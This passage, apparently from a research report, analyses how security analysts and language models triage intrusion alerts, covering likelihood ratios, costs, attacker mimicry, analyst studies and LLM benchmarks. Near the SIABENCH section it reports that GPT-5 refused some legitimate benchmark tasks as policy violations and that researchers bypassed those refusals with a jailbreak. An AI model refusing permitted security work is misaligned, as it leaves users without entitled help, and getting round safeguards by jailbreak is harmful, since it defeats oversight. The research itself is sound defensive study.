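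Next, the analyst looks for a change record that approves this task on this server. Suppose a matching record exists for 90% of benign alerts and for 5% of attacks, perhaps because the intruder acted during similar approved work. A matching record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or 1/18, which lowers the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18,000. A missing record has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, which raises the chance to about 1%. About 99 in 100 alerts without a record are still harmless, because administrators sometimes forget to file one.

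An analyst can multiply the ratios of several details only if the details are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely, either within attacks or within benign activity. Suppose the analyst thinks that the evening hour, the use of PsExec and the fitting name are each ten times rarer in attacks. Multiplying the three ratios lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of 1,000. But an intruder who uses the backup routine as a cover story will choose all three together, so the second and third details add very little to the first. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that classifiers that assume independence usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

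A classifier's score also depends on the base rate in its training data. More than three quarters of the labeled commands in Ongun and colleagues' study were malicious. Suppose a classifier trained on such data gives a command a 90% chance of being malicious, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds in the training data were already about 3.4 to 1, so the command's text has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7. In a queue where 1 alert in 1,000 is real, the same command would have about a 1 in 375 chance of being malicious.

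Elkan proves a general formula for this correction. The formula assumes that attacks look the same in the training data as in the queue, and that benign activity does too. That assumption fails once intruders start copying administrators.

### What each mistake costs

It can be rational to act against the most probable explanation when wrongly accepting it would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Elkan gives the example of a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Refusing it would annoy an honest customer, but approving it could lose the bank the full amount, so refusing can still be rational. Missed attacks and unnecessary investigations also differ in how much harm they do, so *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats triage as a cost-sensitive decision.

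Suppose an investigation costs $100 and a missed intrusion costs $500,000. If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing the alert costs *p* × $500,000 on average. Escalating is cheaper when that exceeds $100, so when *p* is above 100 ÷ 500,000, or 1 in 5,000.

| What the analyst knows | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that there is an alert | None | 1 in 1,000 | Escalate |
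| Fitting name, which intruders rarely use | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | Close |
| Fitting name, which intruders use as often as administrators | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Escalate |
| Matching change record | 1/18 | 1 in 18,000 | Close |
| No matching change record | 9.5 | 1 in 106 | Escalate |

The second and third rows describe the same alert. An analyst who believes that intruders rarely use such names closes it and expects an average loss of 50. If intruders in fact copy the names, the average loss is 500, five times the cost of an investigation.

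These decisions depend heavily on the assumed numbers. On a test machine where an intrusion would cost only 50,000, the threshold is 1 in 500, so it is right to close an alert that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If only 1 alert in 10,000 were real, as at the supercomputing center, closing an alert would be right unless evidence pointed to an attack. The calculation also assumes that an investigation always stops the attack. If investigations stopped only half of attacks, they would prevent an average loss of 250,000 per attack, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 2,500.

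A correct policy will still miss some attacks. If the SOC in the example closes every alert with a matching change record, it closes 8,991 benign alerts a day and one real attack about every two days. Each day, investigating all of those alerts would cost about 900,000 and prevent average losses of 250,000.

The same can be true of an analyst's judgment. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate incidents, second-tier analysts detect about 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of benign alerts. If an analyst in the middle of both ranges dismissed an alert from the example's queue, the chance that it was an attack would be about 1 in 6,000. That is just under the threshold, so closing the alert would be right, even though this analyst misses one attack in eight. The analyst would also escalate about 2,500 benign alerts a day.

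### When there isn't enough time

No SOC of ordinary size could investigate 2,500 alerts a day, and the threshold in the example would require even more investigations. An alert the analyst knows nothing about has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, so investigating the whole queue is justified by the cost calculation. At half an hour each, 10,000 investigations a day would take 625 analysts working eight-hour days, and a team of ten can complete only 160.

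When a team has more alerts worth investigating than it has time for, it should rank them by the chance of an attack multiplied by the likely damage, then work down the list until the day ends. An alert with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack may be worth investigating on its own but still have to wait behind more urgent ones.

Good evidence helps the team decide which alerts to check first. About 1,008 of the day's alerts have no matching change record, and they include at least nine of the ten attacks. If the team picks 160 of these at random, it will find about 1.5 attacks a day, compared with about one every six days if it picks 160 from the whole queue. To do better, it needs evidence that distinguishes among the alerts without records, such as the program that each task starts.

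An analyst who closes an alert for lack of time hasn't accepted its innocent explanation. If the SOC marks that alert "benign", the same label it uses for alerts an analyst checked and found innocent, nobody can tell later which ones were checked. The labels would also be misleading as training data for a classifier.

The team can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them makes a detection system useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. In the running example, an analyst might leave the alert open overnight and look again if the new task contacts an unfamiliar server, but a real intruder would keep access in the meantime.

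### Evidence that an intruder can produce freely

A fitting name is weaker evidence of innocence the more easily an intruder can choose one. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no effort or expense and nobody can verify it. A signal is more credible when it is harder for a dishonest sender to produce than for an honest one.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo et al., 2015) uses school admissions to illustrate the problem. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school well. But if a school used that number to choose students, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, people change such a detail whenever the gain from a more favorable decision outweighs the effort and expense of the change. Keeping the criteria secret is not a reliable defense, because they can leak or outsiders can work them out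 from past decisions.

Some details are hard for an attacker to change because the attack depends on them. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malware, which is useless to the spammer without the link. Similarly, an intruder can easily give a scheduled task any name, but the task has to start something useful to the intruder. The program or command it starts is therefore better evidence than the task's name, although an intruder can disguise the program or command too, for instance by side-loading.

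Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues show in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) how an adversary's changes affect the use of Bayes' rule. An intruder who copies administrators changes how often a detail appears in attacks but not how often it appears in benign activity, so only the numerator of the likelihood ratio changes.

Researchers tested an ordinary spam filter on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages, and it missed 94 of the spam messages. When they let a simulated spammer add up to 20 harmless words to each message, the filter missed all 481. They then built a filter that also counted the probability that the spammer had produced a message by adding words to a different spam message. This filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

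Real defenders probably can't expect such a complete recovery, because Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's methods and costs. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead of adding words, the improved filter still missed 164 messages. In a longer version of the word-adding test, the two sides took turns adapting and never settled. Once the spammer used certain words, the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped those words, and they became reassuring again. A task name's value as evidence might rise and fall in the same way.

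An analyst can apply the same correction to the running example. Suppose, as before, that half of benign alerts have a fitting name. Some intruders deliberately copy a fitting name, and 5% of the other intruders have one by chance.

| Intruders who copy names | Likelihood ratio of a fitting name | Chance of an attack | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | Close |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1 in 5,100 | Close |
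| 25% | 0.58 | 1 in 1,700 | Escalate |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1 in 950 | Escalate |
| All | 2 | 1 in 500 | Escalate |

Once slightly more than 5% of intruders copy names, a fitting name no longer justifies closing the alert. If all intruders do, a fitting name is evidence of an attack, because administrators often choose names that don't fit anything. MITRE ATT&CK's many examples show that copying names is an established technique, but not what share of intruders do it.

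Trusting the name does more harm when time is short. Suppose the team investigates alerts with fitting names last, and every intruder copies a fitting name. Among the alerts without a change record, about 500 benign ones have no fitting name, and the team would spend all 160 investigations on those. It would find no attacks, whereas it would find about 1.5 a day if it ignored the names.

### Bias and how to test for it

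In later sections, "bias toward innocent explanations" means giving too much weight to an explanation that the intruder could easily have produced. A missed attack alone doesn't show bias. An analyst who closes the alert in the running example because most alerts are harmless may be wrong about whether the possible harm justifies investigating, but hasn't given the task's name too much weight.

The weight someone gives a detail is their odds of an attack with the detail divided by their odds without it. An analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 without the fitting name and 1 in 10,000 with it is using a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. If the correct ratio is 1, the name should have no effect, and the analyst's odds with it are about ten times too low.

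A paired test can measure how much weight a human analyst or a language model gives to an innocent-looking detail. The tester takes an alert from a known attack and makes two copies that differ only in that detail. For example, one task might have the backup vendor's name and the other a plain name such as "Task1", while the account, hour, server and program stay the same. The analyst or model judges each copy without seeing the other. The tester can calculate the weight directly if the answers are probabilities, or count how many answers change if they are only verdicts. If a model escalates 80 of 100 attacks when the tasks have plain names, but only 50 of the same attacks when they have the vendor's name, the name has caused it to miss 30 more attacks.

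The tester should choose the comparison name carefully, because a string of random letters might itself look suspicious and exaggerate the effect. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should run identical copies to find out how many verdicts change by chance.

The test should also include a detail that ought to change the verdict, such as a matching change record that the intruder could not have created, because a model that ignores all the details would show no bias toward the name but would be useless for triage. Ideally, the record has a large effect on the verdict and the name has little or none.

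A test of how well analysts or models judge alerts should include benign ones. In an experiment described in *Detecting Deception*, 24 partners in accounting firms reviewed four cases without knowing that all were based on real companies that had committed fraud. Many missed the manipulation, but a few consistently found it, and *Detecting Deception* attributes their success to heuristics they had learned from experience. However, because every case involved fraud, an auditor who suspected every company would also have had a perfect score. Similarly, a model that escalates every alert would get a perfect score on a test that contained only attacks.

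A small effect of the name on verdicts is hard to interpret. If only a few intruders copy names, a fitting name is weak evidence of innocence and should shift the verdict somewhat. Nobody knows the exact share of intruders who copy names, so the test can't measure the bias exactly. A large effect is much clearer evidence of bias, for example if a name that anyone can type changes as many verdicts as an approval that the intruder can't forge.

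### The objection that most explanations are true

Analysts are right to believe innocent explanations, because most are true. The security practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. Refusing every innocent explanation would also overwhelm a SOC. In the example, the team would face 10,000 investigations a day and can do 160.

But the starting odds of 1 to 999 already reflect that most explanations are true. An analyst who thinks "these alerts are usually harmless, and this one even has a backup product's name" counts that fact twice, unless the name is rarer in attacks than in harmless activity. If intruders copy the name as often as administrators use it, the alert is just as likely to be harmless as any other in the queue.

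An analyst can give the name no weight and still accept the innocent explanation. The alert is still very probably harmless, and a matching change record can justify closing it. The record's value depends on who can write to the ticketing system, because a record that the intruder could create with the stolen administrator's account would be no better evidence than the name.

Analysts can also give good evidence too little weight. If the team in the example distrusted all change records because intruders are known to lie, it would put 8,991 harmless alerts a day back into the queue. It would then use most of its 160 investigations on them, leaving far fewer for the 1,008 alerts that contain nearly all the attacks.

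## Why do human analysts close alerts that were real?

Analysts sometimes close an alert on a real attack after accepting an innocent explanation for it. In other cases, nobody reads the alert in time. Only the first kind of failure is evidence of whether analysts believe innocent explanations too readily.

### What analysts say about false alarms

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs for about an hour each. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms. Estimates of how many investigated alerts were real threats varied widely. One respondent said 1 in 100, and another said 50 in 200. The "99%" in the study's title comes from an interviewee who said that 99% of the SOC's alarms were false but analysts still had to look at them.

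The interviewees counted most of these as benign triggers. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java, so a rule that detects those versions sends the SOC a large number of alerts that nobody will act on.

Analysts also often lacked the facts that would have explained an alert. One SOC saw a huge amount of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team, which sat next to it but didn't know the cause either. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about. Another team investigated large outgoing connections from a customer to a different company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company. Some analysts with government customers never see the network diagrams because they are classified.

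In both investigations the innocent explanation was true, and the analysts could not have found it in the alert. After enough experiences like these, an analyst might start to assume that an innocent explanation exists even when nobody has found one. That could plausibly lead to missed attacks, but the interviews don't test this.

Some SOCs also judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Analysts at outside security providers may instead pass too many alerts to the customer for fear of missing something. Analysts give less attention to alerts that don't include the reason they fired, and one interviewee said he couldn't have much respect for a tool that didn't provide one.

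According to Alahmadi and colleagues, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, an earlier interview study by Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), found that practitioners did not consider false alarms a significant issue. The same study found that SOC managers and their analysts often disagree, so the answer may depend on which group a researcher asks. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, mostly in the European security industry, and relied on what people said about their own work. Their study explains why analysts expect alerts to have harmless causes, but it does not measure how often that expectation leads them to close a real alert.

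### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested the judgment of 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe, using six past cases from the SOC's own systems. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but could not use AI or talk to one another. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and explained why in their own words.

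| Case | Study's classification | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own vulnerability scanner | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Connection to an attacker's control server | Real threat | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets from a Wi-Fi device | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
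| Malicious PowerShell script | Real threat | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right 60 times out of 72, but they gave a valid explanation for fewer than 40% of those correct verdicts. In the developer case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed the alarm, but only one could say why it was false. Some confirmed that they had dismissed it because the activity felt normal. An intruder working from a developer's computer could produce traffic that feels just as normal, and an analyst relying on that feeling would close that alert too.

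The analysts called the two real threats false alarms in 4 of 23 verdicts and judged the four harmless cases to be threats in 5 of 46. These numbers are too small to show that the analysts leaned toward innocent explanations.

Security software had blocked both real threats in the exercise, and one of the weakest performers wrote that the action "was prevented, it is OK". But a blocked connection to an attacker's control server means something on the computer tried to connect, and an analyst still needs to find out what.

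Many participants complained that information was missing, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database, so the difficulty was finding it within a few minutes. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. The best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the asset database, while one of the worst finished in 18 minutes without looking at the addresses or domains. Some analysts may have known the right reason but expressed it badly because they had little practice writing explanations.

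Analysts may judge alerts more accurately when a tool picks out the relevant facts for them. In an experiment with one such tool, *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants classified 65.4% of alerts correctly on their own and 86.5% with one version of the tool, and they worked faster with it. With another version they did no better than on their own, but they always used that version last, which may have affected the result.

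### Do people miss attacks because attacks are rare?

A third of the cases in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise were real threats, a far larger share than in an ordinary queue. The difference matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

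Experts show a similar effect in their daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the inserted mammograms showed cancer, but because most of the workload was ordinary cases, only about 1% of all the images the radiologists saw showed cancer. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms by themselves in one session, so half of the images they saw showed cancer, and they missed 12%.

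Most of the cancers missed in the clinic were visible. In the later session, seven of the 15 were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew the second session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, since no patient depended on their answers.

The prevalence effect is partly a sensible response to the base rate. Psychologists attribute much of it to people demanding more evidence before they report something rare, and an ambiguous sign is less likely to be cancer when cancer is rare. But people who expect to find nothing also stop looking sooner, so an analyst might stop before reaching the log field that contradicts the innocent explanation.

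*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested whether false alarms have this effect on alert triage. The participants, mostly students, judged 50 "impossible travel" alerts, which flag logins to one account from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time available. Half of the alerts were false for one group and 86% for the other. Nobody told the participants these rates or whether their answers were right.

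| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Real attacks caught, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real attacks caught, average | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alerts that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alerts, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms took longer, but the difference in attacks caught was not statistically significant. Each person in that group had only seven real attacks to find, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

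The change in the mix of alerts is enough to explain nearly all of the large drop in the share of escalations that were correct, so the drop doesn't show that false alarms made people's judgment worse. Suppose someone catches 78% of real attacks and wrongly escalates 25% of harmless alerts. With 25 alerts of each type, about 76% of that person's escalations would be correct. With seven real attacks and 43 harmless alerts, about 34% would be. Both groups in fact judged about three quarters of all their alerts correctly.

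The alerts in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) were also easier to judge than a disguised intrusion. The harmless ones had innocent explanations, such as a traveler's phone connecting through its home network, and participants had a guide that described these explanations. In most of the real attacks, both logins came through ordinary internet providers in cities too far apart to travel between in the time available, so an innocent explanation was unlikely. An intruder who used a VPN to look like a traveling employee would have been harder to detect.

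Other experiments suggest that rarity can matter more. The 2023 study cites Sawyer and Hancock (2018), who found that people missed significantly more malicious emails when only 1% of messages were malicious. It also describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), in which 52% of the alerts one group trained on were real, compared with 12% for another group. Both groups then judged a new set. The group that had seen more attacks in training caught more of the new ones, probably because they had learned better what an attack looked like. They also raised fewer false alarms, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

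This suggests that a SOC could help its analysts by adding simulated attacks to the queue. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials and raised almost no false alarms.

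In later experiments, the benefit of adding targets depended on how closely they resembled the real ones. If the same is true in a SOC, simulated attacks with obvious malware would do little to help analysts notice a malicious task named after a backup product. Reading logs is quite different from searching for a letter, so a SOC would have to test this on its own alerts.

### Alerts that analysts explained away

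A clear public example of people explaining away real alerts comes from the attack on 3CX, a company that makes phone software. Intruders hid malicious code in 3CX's desktop app before the company released it. On March 22, 2023, customers began to report on 3CX's support forum that SentinelOne's EDR software was flagging the app. Some of them took the alerts for false positives. The app came from its usual vendor with a valid signature, and security products sometimes flag new releases by mistake. A week later, CrowdStrike publicly reported malicious activity from the app.

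These customers had read the alerts and concluded that the detection was faulty. The forum doesn't show how many other customers investigated further. Checking the update's signature and source would only have made that explanation more convincing, as with the SolarWinds backdoor.

Target's reason for not acting on a real alert is less clear. Alahmadi and colleagues recount how a newly installed detection tool found the malware that intruders used in 2013 to steal the retailer's customers' card data. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target said in 2014 that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. So someone apparently judged the alert, but Target did not say what innocent explanation the team accepted, if any, and the team may have thought the malware was real but not urgent.

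### Alerts that waited too long

According to the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined the British outsourcing company Capita £14 million in October 2025, Capita's security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes of a malicious file reaching an employee's computer in March 2023. Capita took 58 hours to isolate the computer, although its target for responding was one hour. The regulator found that the SOC was understaffed. Nothing in its account suggests that an analyst believed the activity was harmless.

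The Australian regulator's case against the health insurer Medibank is harder to classify. The regulator alleges that EDR software sent alerts about an intruder to a security team's email address on August 24 and 25, 2022, and that neither Medibank nor its contractor triaged or escalated them appropriately. Someone may have read the alerts and dismissed them, or nobody may have opened them.

Of these four incidents, only 3CX clearly shows people accepting an innocent explanation. Organizations seldom publish an analyst's reasons for closing an alert, and regulators mostly ask whether the response was adequate, not what the analyst believed. Incidents also become public because something went badly wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often analysts make this mistake.

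### An alert that analysts pursued

In June 2023, analysts at the US State Department investigated an alert that they could easily have dismissed. Intruders linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read mail in Exchange Online. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, reported in 2024 that the department's own detection rule had flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal. The analysts contacted Microsoft on June 16.

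It may have helped that the State Department had written the rule for its own systems, using detailed mailbox logs that it paid extra for. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees also trusted alerts from rules they had written themselves more than alerts from commercial products that didn't show why an alert had fired. Analysts who know exactly what a rule looks for can work out what harmless activity would trigger it, then check whether that activity occurred. The State Department's analysts could use the detailed logs for that check.

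A single case can't show which of these factors mattered. The department is also an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, so its analysts had reason to expect more attacks and to fear the consequences of missing one.

### What a closed ticket says about an alert

Analysts' verdicts often become training data. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past actions to close harmless alerts automatically and escalate serious ones. Such a system treats a closed alert as an example of harmless activity, even though the label "benign" is only the analyst's judgment.

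*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) gives each alert a true label, malicious or benign, and a separate label for the analyst's decision, which stays empty if nobody made one.

The earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, shows why unread alerts need their own label. The team has time for 160 investigations. Suppose it picks those alerts at random, judges them all correctly, and closes the other 9,840 as "benign". About 99.9% of the "benign" labels on unread alerts are correct, so the data looks accurate. But the unread alerts include, on average, 9.84 of the ten attacks, so more than 98% of the attacks are in the data as examples of harmless activity.

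If analysts are more likely to close an attack that has a good cover story, the wrong labels among the alerts they did read will be concentrated in the attacks that look most like administration. Adding more tickets from the same SOC won't correct this, because they will contain the same mistake.

Testing a system against these labels hides the analysts' mistakes. If an analyst closed a real attack, the test marks the system correct for closing it too and counts a false alarm if the system escalates it. *CORTEX* notes that systems like AACT report low false-negative rates, but a rate measured against analysts' verdicts can't include attacks that the analysts missed.

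Even careful reviewers can disagree about the correct label. Moosmann and colleagues classify the Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm, yet they write in a footnote that the machine should never have sent this traffic and call the alarm true. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who were counted as correct for dismissing the alarm were wrong.

Analysts' written reasons are no safer to train on than their verdicts. More than half of the correct verdicts in that study had a wrong, vague or missing explanation, so a system trained on the explanations would often learn a bad reason for a correct verdict. A mistaken verdict can also affect later alerts after its ticket is closed, if an engineer adds an exception to the detection rule to prevent similar alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

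A SOC can make its labels more useful by recording whether anyone investigated each alert and which fact justified closing it, such as a matching change record. When an intrusion is discovered later, analysts can correct the labels on its earlier alerts. Simulated attacks also help, because the people who ran them know which alerts were real, whatever the analyst decided.

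## How well do language models tell attacks from ordinary activity?

To measure how often a language model misjudges alerts, researchers need cases whose correct labels they already know, usually taken from recorded exercises with staged attacks. A benchmark is a set of such cases with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The benchmarks in this section contain both attacks and harmless activity, so they can show how often a model dismisses real attacks and how often it flags harmless activity. None of them includes invented innocent explanations, and testing how a model responds to those takes a different kind of experiment.

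### Two benchmarks with many false alarms

On SecAlertBench, a benchmark of 8,322 security alerts, 16 models caught 79.7% of the attacks on average, and their false-alarm rate averaged 44.1%. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real attacks, a model with these rates would escalate about 4,400 alerts, including eight of the ten attacks, but the team can investigate only 160.

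Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) present AuditBench in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. AuditBench uses system audit logs, which are the operating system's records of events such as a program starting, a file being opened or a connection to another computer. The researchers staged 25 of its 51 scenarios on their own machines and took the other 26 from OpTC, a large public set of logs from DARPA, the US defense research agency. Fifteen scenarios are entirely benign, and five of those come from false alarms that a machine-learning detector raised on the OpTC logs.

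In the task closest to alert triage, a model decides whether logs show an attack. The logs are too long to read at once, so the software splits them into 400-line blocks and the model judges each one. The table combines the results from both sources.

| Model | Attacks caught (of 10) | Benign blocks flagged (of 166) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 12 (7%) |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 15 (9%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 24 (14%) |
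| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 133 (80%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 134 (81%) |

The scoring inflates the numbers in the middle column, because a model gets credit for catching an attack if it flags any block in the scenario, and most attack scenarios have several. A program that flagged 80% of all blocks at random would catch an attack spread over five blocks more than 99.9% of the time. The two Gemini models' perfect scores are therefore very weak evidence that they can tell attacks from ordinary activity.

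Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks, which people can choose freely. In one case, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" ran a script called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat with full system rights. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name "the most damning evidence". The logs come from a part of the dataset that DARPA labels benign, and an administrator might well use such a task to remove old log archives.

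Four of the 19 are hard to label without knowing more about the organization. They include a program that switched off system integrity checks and a PowerShell script that opened an outside connection. An analyst would want to know who had asked for these changes, and the logs don't include that information.

The same models missed at least half the instances of lateral movement, which is an intruder's movement from one computer to others in a network. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, finding 12 of 24, and GPT-5 found only two. Of the benchmark's four tasks, this one most resembles the running example, because both administrators and intruders start programs on remote computers. The scoring may explain some of the misses, since a model had to name the right time and target computer to get credit. Still, the results suggest that the models don't simply suspect everything.

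Small changes to the instructions also affected models differently. The researchers rewrote their prompts to give more examples and rule out common false alarms. On the triage task with the compact form of the logs, this raised Llama 4's overall score from 0.17 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. A SOC can't assume that instructions tuned for one model will suit another.

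### Network alerts with clear answers

Models did much better on SIABENCH, which *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes. Its triage part has 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false, that two widely used network detection programs raised using their standard rules. The model receives each alert with a recording of about 10,000 network packets and can run analysis tools on the recording before answering "true positive" or "false positive".

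| Model | Real attacks missed (of 55) | False alerts called real (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 (2%) | 7 (9%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 (7%) | 12 (15%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 (15%) | 34 (43%) |

The evidence in this test is probably easier to interpret than the evidence in most SOC alerts. The attacks include traffic floods, password guessing and the Mirai botnet, while much of the benign material is audio, video, text and background traffic. A flood of connection attempts doesn't look much like a video call. The model is also given the right recording, so it doesn't have to decide where to search.

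GPT-5 refused some of the benchmark's tasks as policy violations. The researchers got around the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its restrictions. A SOC that didn't use one might get refusals on some of its alerts.

SIABENCH also has 25 longer investigations, with 229 questions about what the intruder did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 11 models on this part, answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 investigations. A model can therefore be good at recognizing attacks and still not reliably explain them.

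### One attack and one quiet half hour

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, April 2026) tested whether giving a model a fixed procedure improves its verdict. The study used two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one covering an attack with scanning and password guessing and the other a period without attacks. Each set was paired with an invented alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour".

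In the procedure, a first call to the model chooses searches from a short list and may add one search of its own. Software runs the searches, a second call summarizes the results, and a third classifies the case as malicious, benign or uncertain. The third call can also send the case back once for more evidence. Each of four models completed the procedure 100 times for each set of logs.

| Model | Attack: malicious / benign / uncertain | Quiet period: malicious / benign / uncertain |
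|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

On average, the models recognized the attack in about 93% of runs, and they called the quiet period malicious in two of 400. GPT-5-mini never called the attack harmless or the quiet period malicious. But it called the quiet period "uncertain" every time, so it would have left every harmless alert for an analyst.

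Without the procedure, the models had only the alert and a short overview of the logs, and none of them ever recognized the attack. According to the study's table, Gemma called the attack benign every time, Qwen3 in 35 runs and Claude 3 Haiku in one, while GPT-5-mini always answered "uncertain". This contradicts the description in the study's text, according to which all the models called it benign. Gemma also called the quiet period benign every time, so its correct answers there are not evidence that it could tell the two apart.

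The 800 runs with the procedure cover just two situations, one attack and one quiet half hour. The models were fairly consistent, but a different attack or another quiet half hour might have produced quite different numbers. The attack was also easy to see once a model searched for it. One summary listed 286 failed logins for a single user, and the instructions included looking for repeated login failures.

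### Finding an attack inside system logs

Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *HIDBench*, tested nine models on system logs from two DARPA datasets, E3 and E5, and a smaller simulated dataset, NodLink. The logs contain millions of events, so the researchers used the known time of each attack to cut out a window, with an equally long stretch of ordinary activity before and after it. Each model first picked the events that looked most clearly malicious. Software then added the programs, files and connections linked to them, and the model reconstructed the attack from this larger set.

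On average, about 89% of what the models flagged on E3 was malicious, compared with 61% on the noisier E5. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.008% on E3 to 0.128% on E5. On the NodLink logs, some models flagged little and others flagged a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest false-alarm rate there, about 2.1%, consistent with its behavior on AuditBench.

The benchmark doesn't score models on the share of malicious activity they miss, but that share can sometimes be worked out. On one set of E3 logs, everything GPT-4.1 flagged was malicious, yet its Matthews correlation coefficient was only 0.25. This measure combines false alarms and missed attacks into one number, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. When there are no false alarms and attacks are rare, the coefficient is roughly the square root of the share of malicious activity found. GPT-4.1 therefore found only about 6% (0.25²)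 of the activity labeled malicious.

Every window in HIDBench contains an attack, so the benchmark can measure how well a model picks out the attack's parts but not how often the model would report an attack on a day without one.

### ALERT-BENCH and the empty search

ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, is the benchmark closest to a SOC's daily work. They replayed four days of recorded company logs through a working SIEM. The model receives one alert and must decide what to search for, when to stop searching, and whether to close or escalate the alert. The test uses 1,247 alerts, of which 225 (18.0%) belong to an attack.

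The researchers had one model, GPT-4.1, investigate each alert with five common methods:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers.
- ReAct chooses each search after reading the result of the last one, up to five times.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine reviews and may revise its own verdict.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes checking questions about its verdict, answers them, and then decides again.

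The table gives both kinds of error, worked out from the study's published scores.

| Method | Attacks closed (of 225) | Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 (6.4%) |
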